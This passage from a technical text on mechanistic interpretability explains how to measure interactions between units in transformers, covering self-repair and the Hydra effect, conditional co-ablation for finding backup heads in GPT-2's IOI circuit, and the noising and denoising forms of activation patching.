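For a network of two units, F(A,B) is −I/4. In larger networks, F(A,B) averages this value over every combination of the other units, and a typical combination is missing about half of them. This averaging changes which interactions look hierarchical. If any one of three units is enough to produce the output, the Möbius transform is zero for every unit and pair, and only the triple has an interaction. The Fourier coefficient, however, is −1/8 for each unit, each pair and the triple, so the hierarchy holds. The output of an extended XOR depends on whether the number of active units is odd. The hierarchy fails there because the full set has a nonzero coefficient and no smaller group of units does.

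Testing random subsets is also a poor way to find redundancy among many units. If any one of ten units suffices, the output fails only when all ten are missing, which happens in one of every 1,024 random subsets. A few thousand runs would produce only a handful of failures.

### Attention heads and input words

Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using multiple-choice exam questions. Using the interactions it found, they could remove more heads than with an additive method. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a later account, reports that removing heads this way could even improve the model's performance on the task, high-school US history.

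Heads in the early layers contributed almost independently. Interactions mattered more in later layers, and most of their effect came from interactions between heads in the same layer. Since heads in the same layer can't influence each other, these interactions must come from how the rest of the model combines their outputs.

SPEX has also found a four-way interaction in an input. Butler and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem, a standard moral dilemma, changed so that one answer was clearly right. The model answered correctly only 8% of the time. A method based on Shapley values attributed the errors to the word "trolley", but replacing it with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference. SPEX identified an interaction among both uses of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". When the researchers replaced all four, the model almost stopped making the mistake.

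### Testing recovery when the answer is known

Nobody has a complete list of the interactions in a language model, so it is hard to tell whether a method has found the right ones. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, therefore built an artificial system of 64 components with only four effects: two from single components, one from an interaction between components that had no effect separately, and one from a redundant pair. A sparse fit had to find these among 2,080 possibilities, the 64 components and their 2,016 pairs.

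The method identified at least 99% of the planted pairs and predicted the results of new interventions with an R² of at least 0.95, where 1 is perfect prediction. This took 64 measurements for smaller interventions and 72 for larger ones. Methods that ignored pairs never reached an R² of 0.5, even with 256 measurements, because they had no term for the effects of pairs.

With noise added, the fit could still correctly identify which pairs of units interact even after its estimates of how strongly they interact had become too inaccurate to predict new results.

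The choice of subsets also matters, because if every subset that removes A also removes B, no analysis can separate their effects. Erramilli tested a similar case, in which an irrelevant component followed the same pattern as a real one, and found that predicting the results of new subsets helped expose the false match. However, the whole experiment favours sparse recovery because it was designed to have few interactions and its list of components was correct.

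In real networks, the list of components can determine whether there is an interaction at all, even when the computation is the same. Erramilli studied small transformers compiled from a program that detects the letter A followed by B. If the list includes the finished detector, its effect on the output is additive. If it includes only "the previous letter is A" and "the current letter is B", an additive model explains about half the variation in the detector, and adding their product explains all of it.

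### Measuring interactions with derivatives

An experimenter with access to a model's internals can nudge units instead of removing them. The *gradient* gives the effect of a tiny change in each unit, and one backward pass computes it for all of them. The mixed derivatives, ∂²Y/∂A∂B, measure interactions, as in Khemais's formula for I. The *Hessian* is the table of all second derivatives.

A large network's Hessian is enormous, but there is no need to compute all of it. A *Hessian-vector product* gives the change in the whole gradient when the network's activations move slightly in a chosen direction. If the direction involves many units, one product combines information about many pairs, much as removing a random subset does. In Erramilli's artificial system, the gradient and 12 such products were enough for smaller interventions, and the gradient and 24 products were enough for larger ones.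 That system was exactly quadratic, so its second derivatives were the same everywhere and predicted large changes perfectly. Erramilli doesn't assume this holds for transformers.

It can fail badly for redundancy. Compare two circuits with A = B = 1:

| Output | Y intact | Without either one | Without both | I | Gradient | Mixed derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = A + B − AB | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
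| Y = min(1, A + B) | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

Ablation gives the same results for both circuits, and the gradient is zero in both because slightly reducing one unit's activity doesn't change the output. The mixed derivative reveals the redundancy in the first circuit but not in the second. In the second circuit, A + B is 2 and a total of 1 is enough to maintain the output, so the output doesn't change until the two units have lost more than half of their combined activity. Measurements that use only small changes in activity therefore can't detect this redundancy.

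Integrated Hessians, a method that Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee introduced in 2020, deals with part of the problem by averaging second derivatives along a path from a baseline input to the real one. The path passes through states far from the intact network, where the redundancy has an effect. In the second circuit, the second derivative is zero everywhere except at the sharp corner where A + B = 1, where it is undefined. Replacing sharp corners with smooth curves before taking derivatives fixes this.

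A gradient's failure to predict the effect of a large intervention does not by itself show that units interact. In a small transformer, Erramilli found that gradients overestimated the effects of large interventions because the output levelled off. Multiplying every prediction by one fitted number, without adding any interaction terms, raised the average R² on new interventions from 0.818 to 0.960.

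### Groups of heads in the IOI circuit

Treating a group of heads as one unit greatly reduces the number of experiments. Erramilli did this with three groups from the IOI circuit: the name-movers, their backups and the negative name-movers. Across eight kinds of prompt, the strongest interaction was between the name-movers and the negative name-movers. Under mean ablation, removing the name-movers lowered the score by 0.304, and removing the negative name-movers raised it by 2.270. If these effects were independent, removing both groups would raise the score by 1.966. It rose by only 0.136, so I was +1.830. Under zero ablation, I was +1.681.

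Erramilli's explanation is that the negative name-movers suppress a name that other heads are already promoting, so they have much less to suppress without the name-movers. The name-movers and their backups also interacted, with an I of +1.055 on the original prompt template. Beyond the pairwise interactions, a three-way effect of 0.319 remained under mean ablation and 0.601 under zero ablation.

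A second experiment tested whether these interactions help predict the effect of removing an arbitrary selection of heads from the three groups. It used 240 selections on one prompt template. A model that added up separate effects for the groups had an average error of 0.386.

| Interaction added to the model | Average error | R² |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.386 | 0.752 |
| Name-movers and backups | 0.377 | 0.774 |
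| Name-movers and negative name-movers | 0.259 | 0.887 |
| Backups and negative name-movers | 0.386 | 0.754 |
| All three | 0.236 | 0.907 |

The interaction with the backups is large when both groups are completely removed, but including it barely improves the predictions because most selections leave some heads of each group in place. An interaction's importance therefore depends on which removals the experimenter cares about.

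Vaidyanathan and colleagues divided all 144 heads of GPT-2 small into two groups, the 26 heads of the IOI circuit and the 118 others. They removed heads the same way as in their IOI pair tests.

| Heads removed | Fall in the score |
|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| The 118 other heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Removing every head did less damage than removing only the circuit on 860 of the 1,000 prompts. Removing the other heads lowered the score by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was gone, because those heads then pushed the model towards the wrong name. The interaction between the two groups is the difference between these effects, −2.52.

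A chain or an AND gate could also produce a negative I, but neither would make the other heads harmful once the circuit is missing. On prompts where the effect reverses in this way, the sign of I doesn't depend on the choice of scale.

Using such large groups loses detail. The −2.52 is the sum of the interactions of every set that contains at least one head from each group, from pairs up to all 144 heads. Large positive and negative interactions may cancel in this sum, and it doesn't identify which of the 118 heads favour the wrong name.

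## Finding backups that act only after damage

Some units, like B in the toy backup circuit, make no difference until another unit is missing, and then take over its work. Researchers call this kind of compensation *self-repair*. It happens within the same forward pass, while the weights stay fixed, because later units receive a different input and so compute a different output. When a patient recovers, or when Welbourne and Lambon Ralph's reading network is retrained, the connections change.

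### The Hydra effect

To measure self-repair, an experimenter needs to know what an ablation would cost if every other unit carried on as before. This is easy to estimate in a transformer because its logits are, apart from a final rescaling, a sum of what each component writes to the residual stream. A component's own share of a logit is its *direct effect*. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define

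self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the ablated component's direct effect)

If ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared each layer's direct effect on the logit with the total effect of removing that layer in a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that each call for a fact, such as which sport a named player plays, and removed one layer at a time by resampling its output. For most prompts and layers, removal lowered the logit by less than the layer's direct effect, even though later layers also lost the input it gave them. When they removed the attention heads of layer 18 in one example, the heads of layer 20 contributed more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named the effect after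 the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. When they removed a middle layer, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the drop in the logit.

Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads come from *dropout*, a training technique that switches off random units so that a network learns not to depend on any one of them. But the Chinchilla model shows self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would reward a network for being robust to their failure.

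Rushing and Nanda tested single heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They ablated each head of Pythia-1B on a million tokens (words or pieces of words) of its training data, and ran similar tests on other models, including GPT-2 and Llama. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, which was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. On some tokens the model overcompensated, and removing a helpful head raised the logit of the correct token.

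### Recruitment, release and rescaling

Self-repair, defined this way, can happen in at least three ways. In *recruitment*, another unit starts to help. In *release*, a unit that was suppressing the output stops doing so. In *rescaling*, the size of every contribution changes without any unit taking over.

Recruitment and release can produce the same drop in output when a unit is removed. Suppose unit A adds 1 to the output. In a network with recruitment, unit B adds nothing until A is removed, and then adds 0.7. In a network with release, an example from Rushing and Nanda, B subtracts 70% of whatever A adds. Removing A lowers the output by 0.3 in both networks.

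| Mechanism | B's contribution, intact | B's contribution without A | Y intact | L(A) | L(B) | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | 0 | +0.7 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | +0.7 |
| Release | −0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.7 | +0.7 |

In both networks, removing A causes a loss of 0.3 instead of 1, and I is +0.7. Only B's contribution in the intact network, or the loss from removing B alone, distinguishes the two networks.

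Much of the Hydra effect is release. In the Chinchilla model, compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where the direct effect of the removed attention layer explained 92% of the variance in compensation. Almost all of that compensation came from MLPs that had been lowering the logit of the favoured word and lowered it less after the removal. Rushing and Nanda traced release to individual neurons. On more than 40% of the tokens they examined in Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in a layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. These neurons differed between prompts, so there was no fixed set of backups.

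Rescaling comes from *LayerNorm*, a step that divides the residual stream by a factor S proportional to its size. Removing a head that points the same way as the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller. The new factor S′ is then smaller than S, so every remaining contribution grows. Rushing and Nanda derive the result for a head with only this step after it:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect)

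Suppose the right word has a logit of 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head then changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, instead of −0.5. The 2% rescaling offsets 38% of the damage without any other unit changing its output.

On average, LayerNorm compensated for about 30% of a head's direct effect across many layers. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough guide, partly because they had to cap extreme values at 0 and 100%. The compensation also depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, S/S′ exceeded 1 on 91% of tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. The choice of output score Y also affects how much is repaired. If Y is a logit difference of 3 instead of a logit of 10, the same 2% rescaling repairs only 0.05 of the 0.5 lost.

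Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues separated these contributions on the IOI task in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026). When they zeroed the outputs of the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that most strongly promoted the right name, the score fell by 0.97 less than those heads' direct contribution. Heads that suppress an already favoured name, like the negative name-movers of GPT-2 small, accounted for 0.32 of this difference by suppressing it less. The net response of all other heads and MLPs accounted for 0.51, and normalization accounted for the remaining 0.14. The 0.51 doesn't measure recruitment alone, because it would also include the effect of any MLP that stopped suppressing the name.

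Gupta and colleagues found that self-repair was weaker in larger Pythia models. When ablation removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution, the 410-million-parameter model recovered all of it and ended slightly above its intact score, while the 12-billion-parameter model still lost 0.38 logits. One reason is that the smaller model had more suppression to release, about 1.1 logits compared with 0.2 in the larger model.

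Ahmad and colleagues argue that release alone explains self-repair. They reduced the true-or-false signal in a model's most important neurons step by step and measured the contribution of later units at each dose. Straight lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at doses in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. If a unit switched on only after enough of the signal had gone, its contribution would stay flat and then rise. Of 81 units, 52 moved against the signal and 16 moved with it. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed a straight line, and all seven moved against the signal.

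This is good evidence against a sudden switch, but a straight line is also compatible with recruitment. In the toy backup circuit, B = x(1 − A), so reducing A gradually from 1 to 0 raises B from 0 to 1 in a straight line, even though B never suppressed anything. To establish release, an experimenter has to show that the unit opposed the output in the intact network, but some of the units Ahmad and colleagues studied were inert there.

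They also found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked. Rushing and Nanda's 30% is consistent with this because it is a share of the removed head's direct effect, not of the responding units' change.

### Conditional co-ablation

An experimenter who already knows some important units can search for their backups directly. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proposes a procedure that starts from a *primary set* S, such as the three IOI name-movers:

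1. Run the intact network and record all its logits.
2. Ablate each candidate unit u alone and record how the logits change.
3. Ablate the whole primary set and record the new logits.
4. With the primary set still ablated, ablate each candidate as well and record the further change.
5. Subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 4, and rank the candidates by the result.

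A backup should have a small effect in step 2 and a large one in step 4. An irrelevant unit has little effect in either, and a unit that is equally important in both gets a score near zero.

With a single output score, the corresponding growth would be

growth of u = L(S and u) − L(S) − L(u)

which is I(S,u), with the primary set treated as one unit. By the Möbius transform, it equals the sum of all the interactions between u and members of S, including those that involve several members at once. The procedure gets this total without measuring the terms separately. With three name-movers and 141 candidate heads, it takes 283 ablated runs per prompt. Testing every candidate against every name-mover separately would take 567 and would still miss the higher-order interactions.

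The actual method measures the change in every logit, so the experimenter doesn't have to specify the right answer. If vᵢ is the change in the logit of word i, and pᵢ the intact model's probability for that word, the size of the change is

E(v) = Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²

where v̄ is the average of the changes, weighted by the same probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore counts as no change, which is right because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. But E has no sign. A unit that becomes more harmful after the primary set is gone can score as highly as one that becomes more helpful.

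### Why the intact network can hide a backup

The method needs the second set of ablations because a unit's behaviour in the intact network may contain no trace of its role as a backup. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves this with a small example. Let q be 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is missing. Two other units, b and n, are both equal to 1, and the output is

Y = q + (1 − q)b

While q is 1, the term with b disappears and Y is 1. Neither ablating b nor changing it slightly affects Y, so b's gradient is zero. The same is true of n, which doesn't appear in the formula. Since b and n have the same activation, gradient and single loss, any score calculated from these three quantities must be the same for both. Once the primary set is removed, Y equals b. Ablating b then lowers Y from 1 to 0, while ablating n still has no effect.

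Here b is dormant in that its activity has no effect, although its activation is not zero. The toy backup, whose activation is zero, poses the same problem. Measurements of it match those of a unit that connects to the output in the same way but never becomes active.

The proof covers only information about each unit by itself, so relations between units in the intact network can still be informative. Ranking GPT-2 small's heads by how closely the size of their output correlated with that of the name-movers identified the documented backups almost as well as conditional co-ablation did. Such correlations can suggest candidates, but two heads can be active together without either compensating for the other.

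### Backups in the IOI circuit

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the intact model's score on the IOI prompts averaged 2.57. The researchers removed the name-movers and the eight documented backups by setting their outputs to zero.

| Heads removed | Sum of the single losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Each group looks dispensable while the other is present. The interaction between the groups is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72.

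The direct contributions change much more than the small loss of 0.28 suggests. Removing the name-movers takes away 2.52. The eight documented backups then raise their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68, and the other 133 heads go from −0.77 to +0.39, so the backups supply slightly less than half of the heads' response. The backups' combined contribution was already positive before the removal, so their part is not just release. The other heads include the negative name-movers, which probably have less to suppress once the name-movers are gone.

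The researchers tested how well the ranking separated the eight backups from the 133 other candidate heads. They used the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head from the other 133. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Basis of the ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing each head from the intact network | 0.603 |
| Best of the standard intact-network scores, based on gradients | 0.665 |
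| Effect of removing each head once the name-movers are gone | 0.758 |
| Growth between the two conditions | 0.941 |
| Growth after removing a matched wrong set instead | about 0.40 |

For the last row, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 sets that best matched the name-movers in depth, damage to the score and overall change to the output. Removing these sets didn't reveal the backups, so the result depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the network is disturbed.

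Rescaling doesn't explain the result either. Holding the LayerNorm factors at their intact values raised the AUC to 0.983. The method also worked with mean ablation (0.974) and resample ablation (0.961).

Even with a high AUC, there can still be many false positives near the top of a list, because most candidates are not backups. Only four of the eight documented heads were in the top eight, and six were in the top 20. The test is also partly circular, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the name-movers. The researchers therefore built another reference set of five heads using only the intact model's behaviour. These heads attended to the right name and could copy it, but contributed little. The AUC for this set was 0.983, although three of its five heads were also on the original list.

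### Three backups that may not be backups

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found three documented backups that do not depend on the name-movers: heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0. Their effect on the score changes by at most 0.02 when the name-movers are missing. They are among the four backups that most resemble name-movers. The effect of head 10.2 rises from 0.05 to 0.31, and the effects of heads 10.6 and 11.9 grow by 0.10 and 0.07. The effect of head 11.2 goes from −0.36 to +0.24, so it hurts the task when the name-movers are present and helps when they are missing.

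This looks like a conflict with the original labels, but the studies measured different things.

| Study | Replacement value | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Mean over prompts with no repeated name | Direct effect on the logit difference |
| Vaidyanathan and colleagues | Value from one prompt with no repeated name | Total effect on the logit difference |
| *Conditional Co-Ablation* | Usually zero | Size of the change across all logits |

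Wang and colleagues labelled a head a backup if its direct effect exceeded a 2% threshold after they removed the name-movers, so a head that was equally useful before the removal could also qualify. A head's direct effect can also grow while its total effect stays the same, for example if a later negative name-mover suppresses the extra support for "Mary".

The group result is compatible with Vaidyanathan and colleagues' finding, because the interaction of +0.72 could come mostly from the other five heads. The rankings are harder to reconcile with it, because six of the eight documented backups were in the top 20 for growth, and at least one of those six must be an unresponsive head. That head may respond only under zero ablation or only in logits other than those of the two names, or its growth may be tiny but still larger than most heads'. Measuring all eight heads with the same replacement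 and the same score would resolve the discrepancy. Until then, it is safer to say only that some of the eight heads are backups.

Ranking heads by the size of their effect on the logit difference would miss head 11.2, because its effect reverses sign. When the name-movers are removed, the effect shrinks in absolute value from 0.36 to 0.24, even though the head contributes more to the repair than any other described here.

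### Other models and the choice of primary set

No other language model has a documented list of backups, so the tests on other models were less direct. In eight models with 160 million to 8 billion parameters, the primary set was the four strongest induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen before. The researchers then removed ten further heads chosen by conditional co-ablation and compared the damage with that from removing ten random heads.

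Removing the chosen heads did more damage in all eight models, by an average factor of 6.7 across model families. But heads chosen by a gradient-based score from the intact network, which reached an AUC of only 0.665 on IOI, averaged 6.9. In three of the models, removing the next-strongest induction heads did more damage than removing the chosen ones. Removing any important head does damage, whether or not it was compensating for another, so this test shows that the method finds important heads, but not that it finds backups better than simpler methods do.

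The method also requires the experimenter to supply the primary set. On IOI, one correct name-mover was enough for an AUC of 0.94. Adding four heads from outside the circuit to the three name-movers lowered the AUC to 0.74, and using the induction heads instead gave 0.36. If the experimenter doesn't know which units a backup compensates for, they must again search a number of subsets that grows exponentially with the number of units.

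### Freezing the response

A unit can become more important after an ablation without changing its behaviour. In the toy OR circuit, removing A makes B essential, but B's activation is 1 throughout. *Freezing* tests for a change in behaviour. The experimenter ablates A while holding B at the value it had in the intact network, so that B can't respond. Joint ablation can't distinguish an OR circuit from a backup circuit, or an AND circuit from a chain, but freezing can.

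| Circuit | B's frozen value | L(A), B free to respond | Loss from ablating A, B frozen | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Chain | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dormant backup | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Suppression | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the OR circuit, B already supports the output, so freezing it does no harm. In the backup circuit, freezing keeps B at 0 and prevents the repair. In the chain, B would pass on the damage, but freezing it at 1 protects the output. In the AND circuit, B doesn't depend on A, so freezing B makes no difference and the output still fails.

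The last column is the part of A's effect that comes through B's response. It is positive when the response repairs damage and negative when it transmits damage. Unlike I, it depends on which unit we ablate and which one responds. Ablating B with A frozen gives the ordinary L(B) in all six circuits, because A never responds to B.

Freezing doesn't distinguish recruitment from release. In the earlier example with a repair of 0.7, holding the recruited unit at 0 raises the loss from 0.3 to 1. Holding the suppressor at −0.7 also raises it to 1, because the suppressor keeps subtracting after A's contribution is gone. To tell the two cases apart, the experimenter still has to check whether B was opposing the output in the intact network. Freezing also combines an ablated A with B's value from the intact network, and natural inputs may never produce that combination.

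*Conditional Co-Ablation* reports this test for the IOI circuit. With the name-movers ablated, freezing the eight documented backups at their intact values lowered the score by a further 0.57, so at least some of them respond to the ablation, and their response supports the output. Freezing the top eight heads from the conditional ranking lowered the score by 0.90, although only four of them were documented backups. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.37.

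A larger freezing loss doesn't always mean a better list of backups. The researchers also ranked heads by how much their direct contribution to the right name increased after the name-movers were removed. Freezing the top eight heads in that ranking gave a freezing loss of 1.62, but the set repeatedly included head 10.7, a negative name-mover. Freezing this head keeps it suppressing "Mary" as strongly as it did before the removal, even though the name-movers are no longer promoting that name.

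## Swapping activations between inputs

Freezing holds a unit at the value it had on the same input. An experimenter can also give the unit the value it takes on a different input, chosen to differ from the first in a known way. This is *activation patching*. It needs a *clean* prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour of interest, and a *corrupted* prompt, on which it doesn't. For the IOI task, the clean prompt might be the earlier sentence about Mary and John, and the corrupted prompt might be

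> When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to

The output score is still the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It should be near zero on the corrupted prompt, which contains neither name. The experimenter runs the model on both prompts and saves all the activations. They then run it on one prompt again, replacing one unit's activation with the value saved from the other prompt and letting the later units compute as usual.

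Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the direction of the swap matters. *Noising* puts the unit's corrupted activation into the clean run, and *denoising* puts its clean activation into the corrupted run:

noising effect = (Y clean) − (Y clean, with A corrupted)

denoising effect = (Y corrupted, with A clean) − (Y corrupted)

Noising is resample ablation with a deliberately chosen partner input. It tests whether the unit's clean activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Denoising puts the clean activation into a run that lacked it, and tests whether this is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

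Swapping activations between two prompts can only find units that respond to the difference between them. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Swapping activations with "The Louvre is in" locates the units that deal with the landmark. Swapping with an Italian translation locates the units that deal with the language. If a unit does the same work on both prompts, swapping its activation has no effect, whichever prompt the activation comes from and even if the unit is essential.

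A component can also be sufficient to restore a prediction without performing the whole computation. In another of their examples, a head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer combines the two words and predicts "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, denoising the neuron alone restores the prediction, because its clean activation already contains the result of everything before it. Denoising the head alone does not restore it, because the word "Peace" is still missing. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both words.

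### The toy circuits in both directions

For the six toy circuits, let x = 1 be the clean input and x = 0 the corrupted one. Every unit is 0 when x = 0, so noising has the same effect as ablation. INT is the noising effect minus the denoising effect.

| Circuit | Noising A | Denoising A | INT for A | Noising B | Denoising B | INT for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
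| AND | 1 | 0 | +1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Chain | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Dormant backup | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Suppression | 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The AND and OR rows show Heimersheim and Nanda's main result. Corrupting one input of an AND (noising) disrupts its output, but restoring one input (denoising) doesn't recover the output while the other input is still corrupted. With an OR, restoring either input recovers the output, and corrupting only one leaves it intact. Noising therefore finds the inputs of an AND, and denoising finds those of an OR.

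Denoising separates AND from the chain, which joint ablation could not do because I is −1 for both. Restoring A in the chain also restores B, so the output recovers. In the AND circuit B stays corrupted, so the output does not recover. Joint ablation also gave the same values for OR and the dormant backup. Swapping A still gives the same results in both circuits, but swapping B does not, because B is 0 on both inputs in the backup circuit and swapping it has no effect. This difference only helps an experimenter who already suspects B, since a unit with no connection to the output would give the same row of zeros.

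Joint ablation distinguished the additive circuit from the chain, but swapping activations one unit at a time may not. The raw scores can help, since noising A removes half the output in the additive circuit and all of it in the chain. But if the chain runs alongside a third unit C = x, so that Y = B + C, then A and B each account for half the output, as they do in the additive circuit. Noising A and B together then lowers Y by 2 if they are additive and by 1 if they form a chain.

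Denoising can also give false positives. Suppose Y is +3 on the clean prompt and −3 on a corrupted prompt that makes "John" the right answer. A swap that only destroys the model's ability to tell the names apart will move Y from −3 to 0, which the experimenter will record as restoring half the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the logits of the two names separately.

### The interaction inside a patching effect

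Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain the gap between the two effects with causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides an effect into the part that passes through a given intermediate and the part that goes around it. Let Y(r, u) be the score when the rest of the network runs on input r and the unit takes its value from input u, with c for clean and k for corrupted. Then

noising effect = Y(c, c) − Y(c, k)

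denoising effect = Y(k, c) − Y(k, k)

INT = Y(c, c) − Y(c, k) − Y(k, c) + Y(k, k)

and it follows that

noising effect = denoising effect + INT

INT is the change in the unit's effect when the rest of the network switches from the corrupted input to the clean one. If INT is positive, the unit has a stronger effect when the rest of the network runs on the clean input. Most circuit studies use noising and treat the result as the unit's own contribution, so according to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, these studies have unknowingly included INT in that contribution.

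The formula for INT has the same form as the formula for I, with the rest of the network in place of the second unit. For two units in parallel, INT is −I, because I measures how much more A matters when B is missing than when B is present, and INT measures the opposite difference. In the chain, INT is zero instead of −I, because A determines B's value, which leaves no independent route around A for A to interact with.

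A single unit in a transformer is never in that position. An attention head adds its output to the residual stream, which also carries the outputs of earlier layers and of the other heads in the same layer. After a swap, the later layers receive a sum that is partly clean and partly corrupted. If those layers were linear, they would process the two parts separately and INT would be zero. But attention, normalization and the MLPs are nonlinear, so the effect of one part can depend on the other.

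Vaidyanathan and colleagues also derive how large INT can be. Let m be the change in the unit's output between the two prompts, and b the change in everything that goes around it. Both are vectors, and if the later layers are smooth, then

INT = mᵀ H̄ b

|INT| ≤ ‖m‖ × ‖b‖ × (maximum curvature)

H̄ is the Hessian of Y with respect to the residual stream, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the stream's values in the four runs. The maximum curvature is the largest absolute value of Y's second derivative in any direction at any point of that parallelogram.

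For example, suppose the stream is a single number z, the later layers compute Y = z², and z is 1 on the corrupted prompt. On the clean prompt, the unit adds 1 and the bypass adds 2. The four scores are 1 with both corrupted, 4 with only the unit clean, 9 with only the bypass clean, and 16 with both clean. The noising effect is 16 − 9 = 7 and the denoising effect is 4 − 1 = 3, so INT is 7 − 3 = 4. The second derivative of z² is 2 everywhere, so the formula also gives 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. If the prompts were half as far apart, INT would be 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 1, a quarter as large.

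An experiment on six IOI heads in GPT-2 small gradually moved each head's patched activation from its clean value to its corrupted value. INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance from the clean value. The formula predicts this if the curvature stays about the same, because the experiment varied m and kept b fixed.

How much the prompts differ also affects which heads look important. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by noising effect and by denoising effect, then correlated the two rankings. The correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. On the IOI task it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it replaced all the names and repeated none. On Greater-Than it was 0.513. The correlations were lower in larger models, at 0.15 for GPT-2 medium on the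 IOI task and 0.10 for GPT-2 XL on Greater-Than.

Choosing close prompts just to make the rankings agree would be a mistake. When the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names' places, a name still repeats, so the activations of the heads that detect repetition differ little between the prompts. Noising with this corruption leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26. When the corrupted prompt has three different names, noising ranks induction head 5.5 second of all 144 heads. The three-name corruption gives a larger INT, but it also tests more of the mechanism.

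INT is nearly absent from the small transformers that Tracr compiles from human-written code, which are commonly used to test circuit discovery methods. In 99 of 129 of these transformers, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no INT above 0.00001 in absolute value for any unit or pair of inputs. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. INT can arise only when an operation combines the swapped variable with another that also differs between the inputs, for example to compare two counts. A method that performs well on these models may therefore never have been tested on the interactions that cause problems in trained models.

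### Three patterns among the IOI heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues then measured both effects on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, using corrupted prompts with no repeated name. The table shows six of the heads. Rank 1 is the most helpful of all 144.

| Head | Group | Denoising effect | INT | Noising effect | Rank by denoising | Rank by noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name-mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
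| 9.6 | Name-mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | +1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 10.7 | Negative name-mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |
| 11.2 | Backup name-mover | −0.361 | +0.002 | −0.359 | 142 | 141 |

The name-movers, and the backups that behave like them, have a negative INT. Restoring their clean output in a corrupted run raises the score much more than corrupting their output in a clean run lowers it. Head 9.9 has the largest denoising effect in the model, but INT cancels almost nine-tenths of it. For head 9.6, INT more than cancels the denoising effect, so corrupting this name-mover in the clean run raises the score.

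The S-inhibition heads and the heads that detect the repeated name have a denoising effect near zero and a positive INT. They steer the name-movers' attention away from "John", which can't help the model say "Mary" when "Mary" isn't in the prompt. Their signal and the names it applies to therefore act like the two inputs of an AND. A serial dependence in a real transformer can look like an AND for the same reason, as Heimersheim and Nanda say it does, although the toy chain does not. The later head needs both the earlier head's signal and something else from the residual stream.

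The two negative name-movers have a negative denoising effect and a positive INT, so they do somewhat less harm in the clean run than in the corrupted one.

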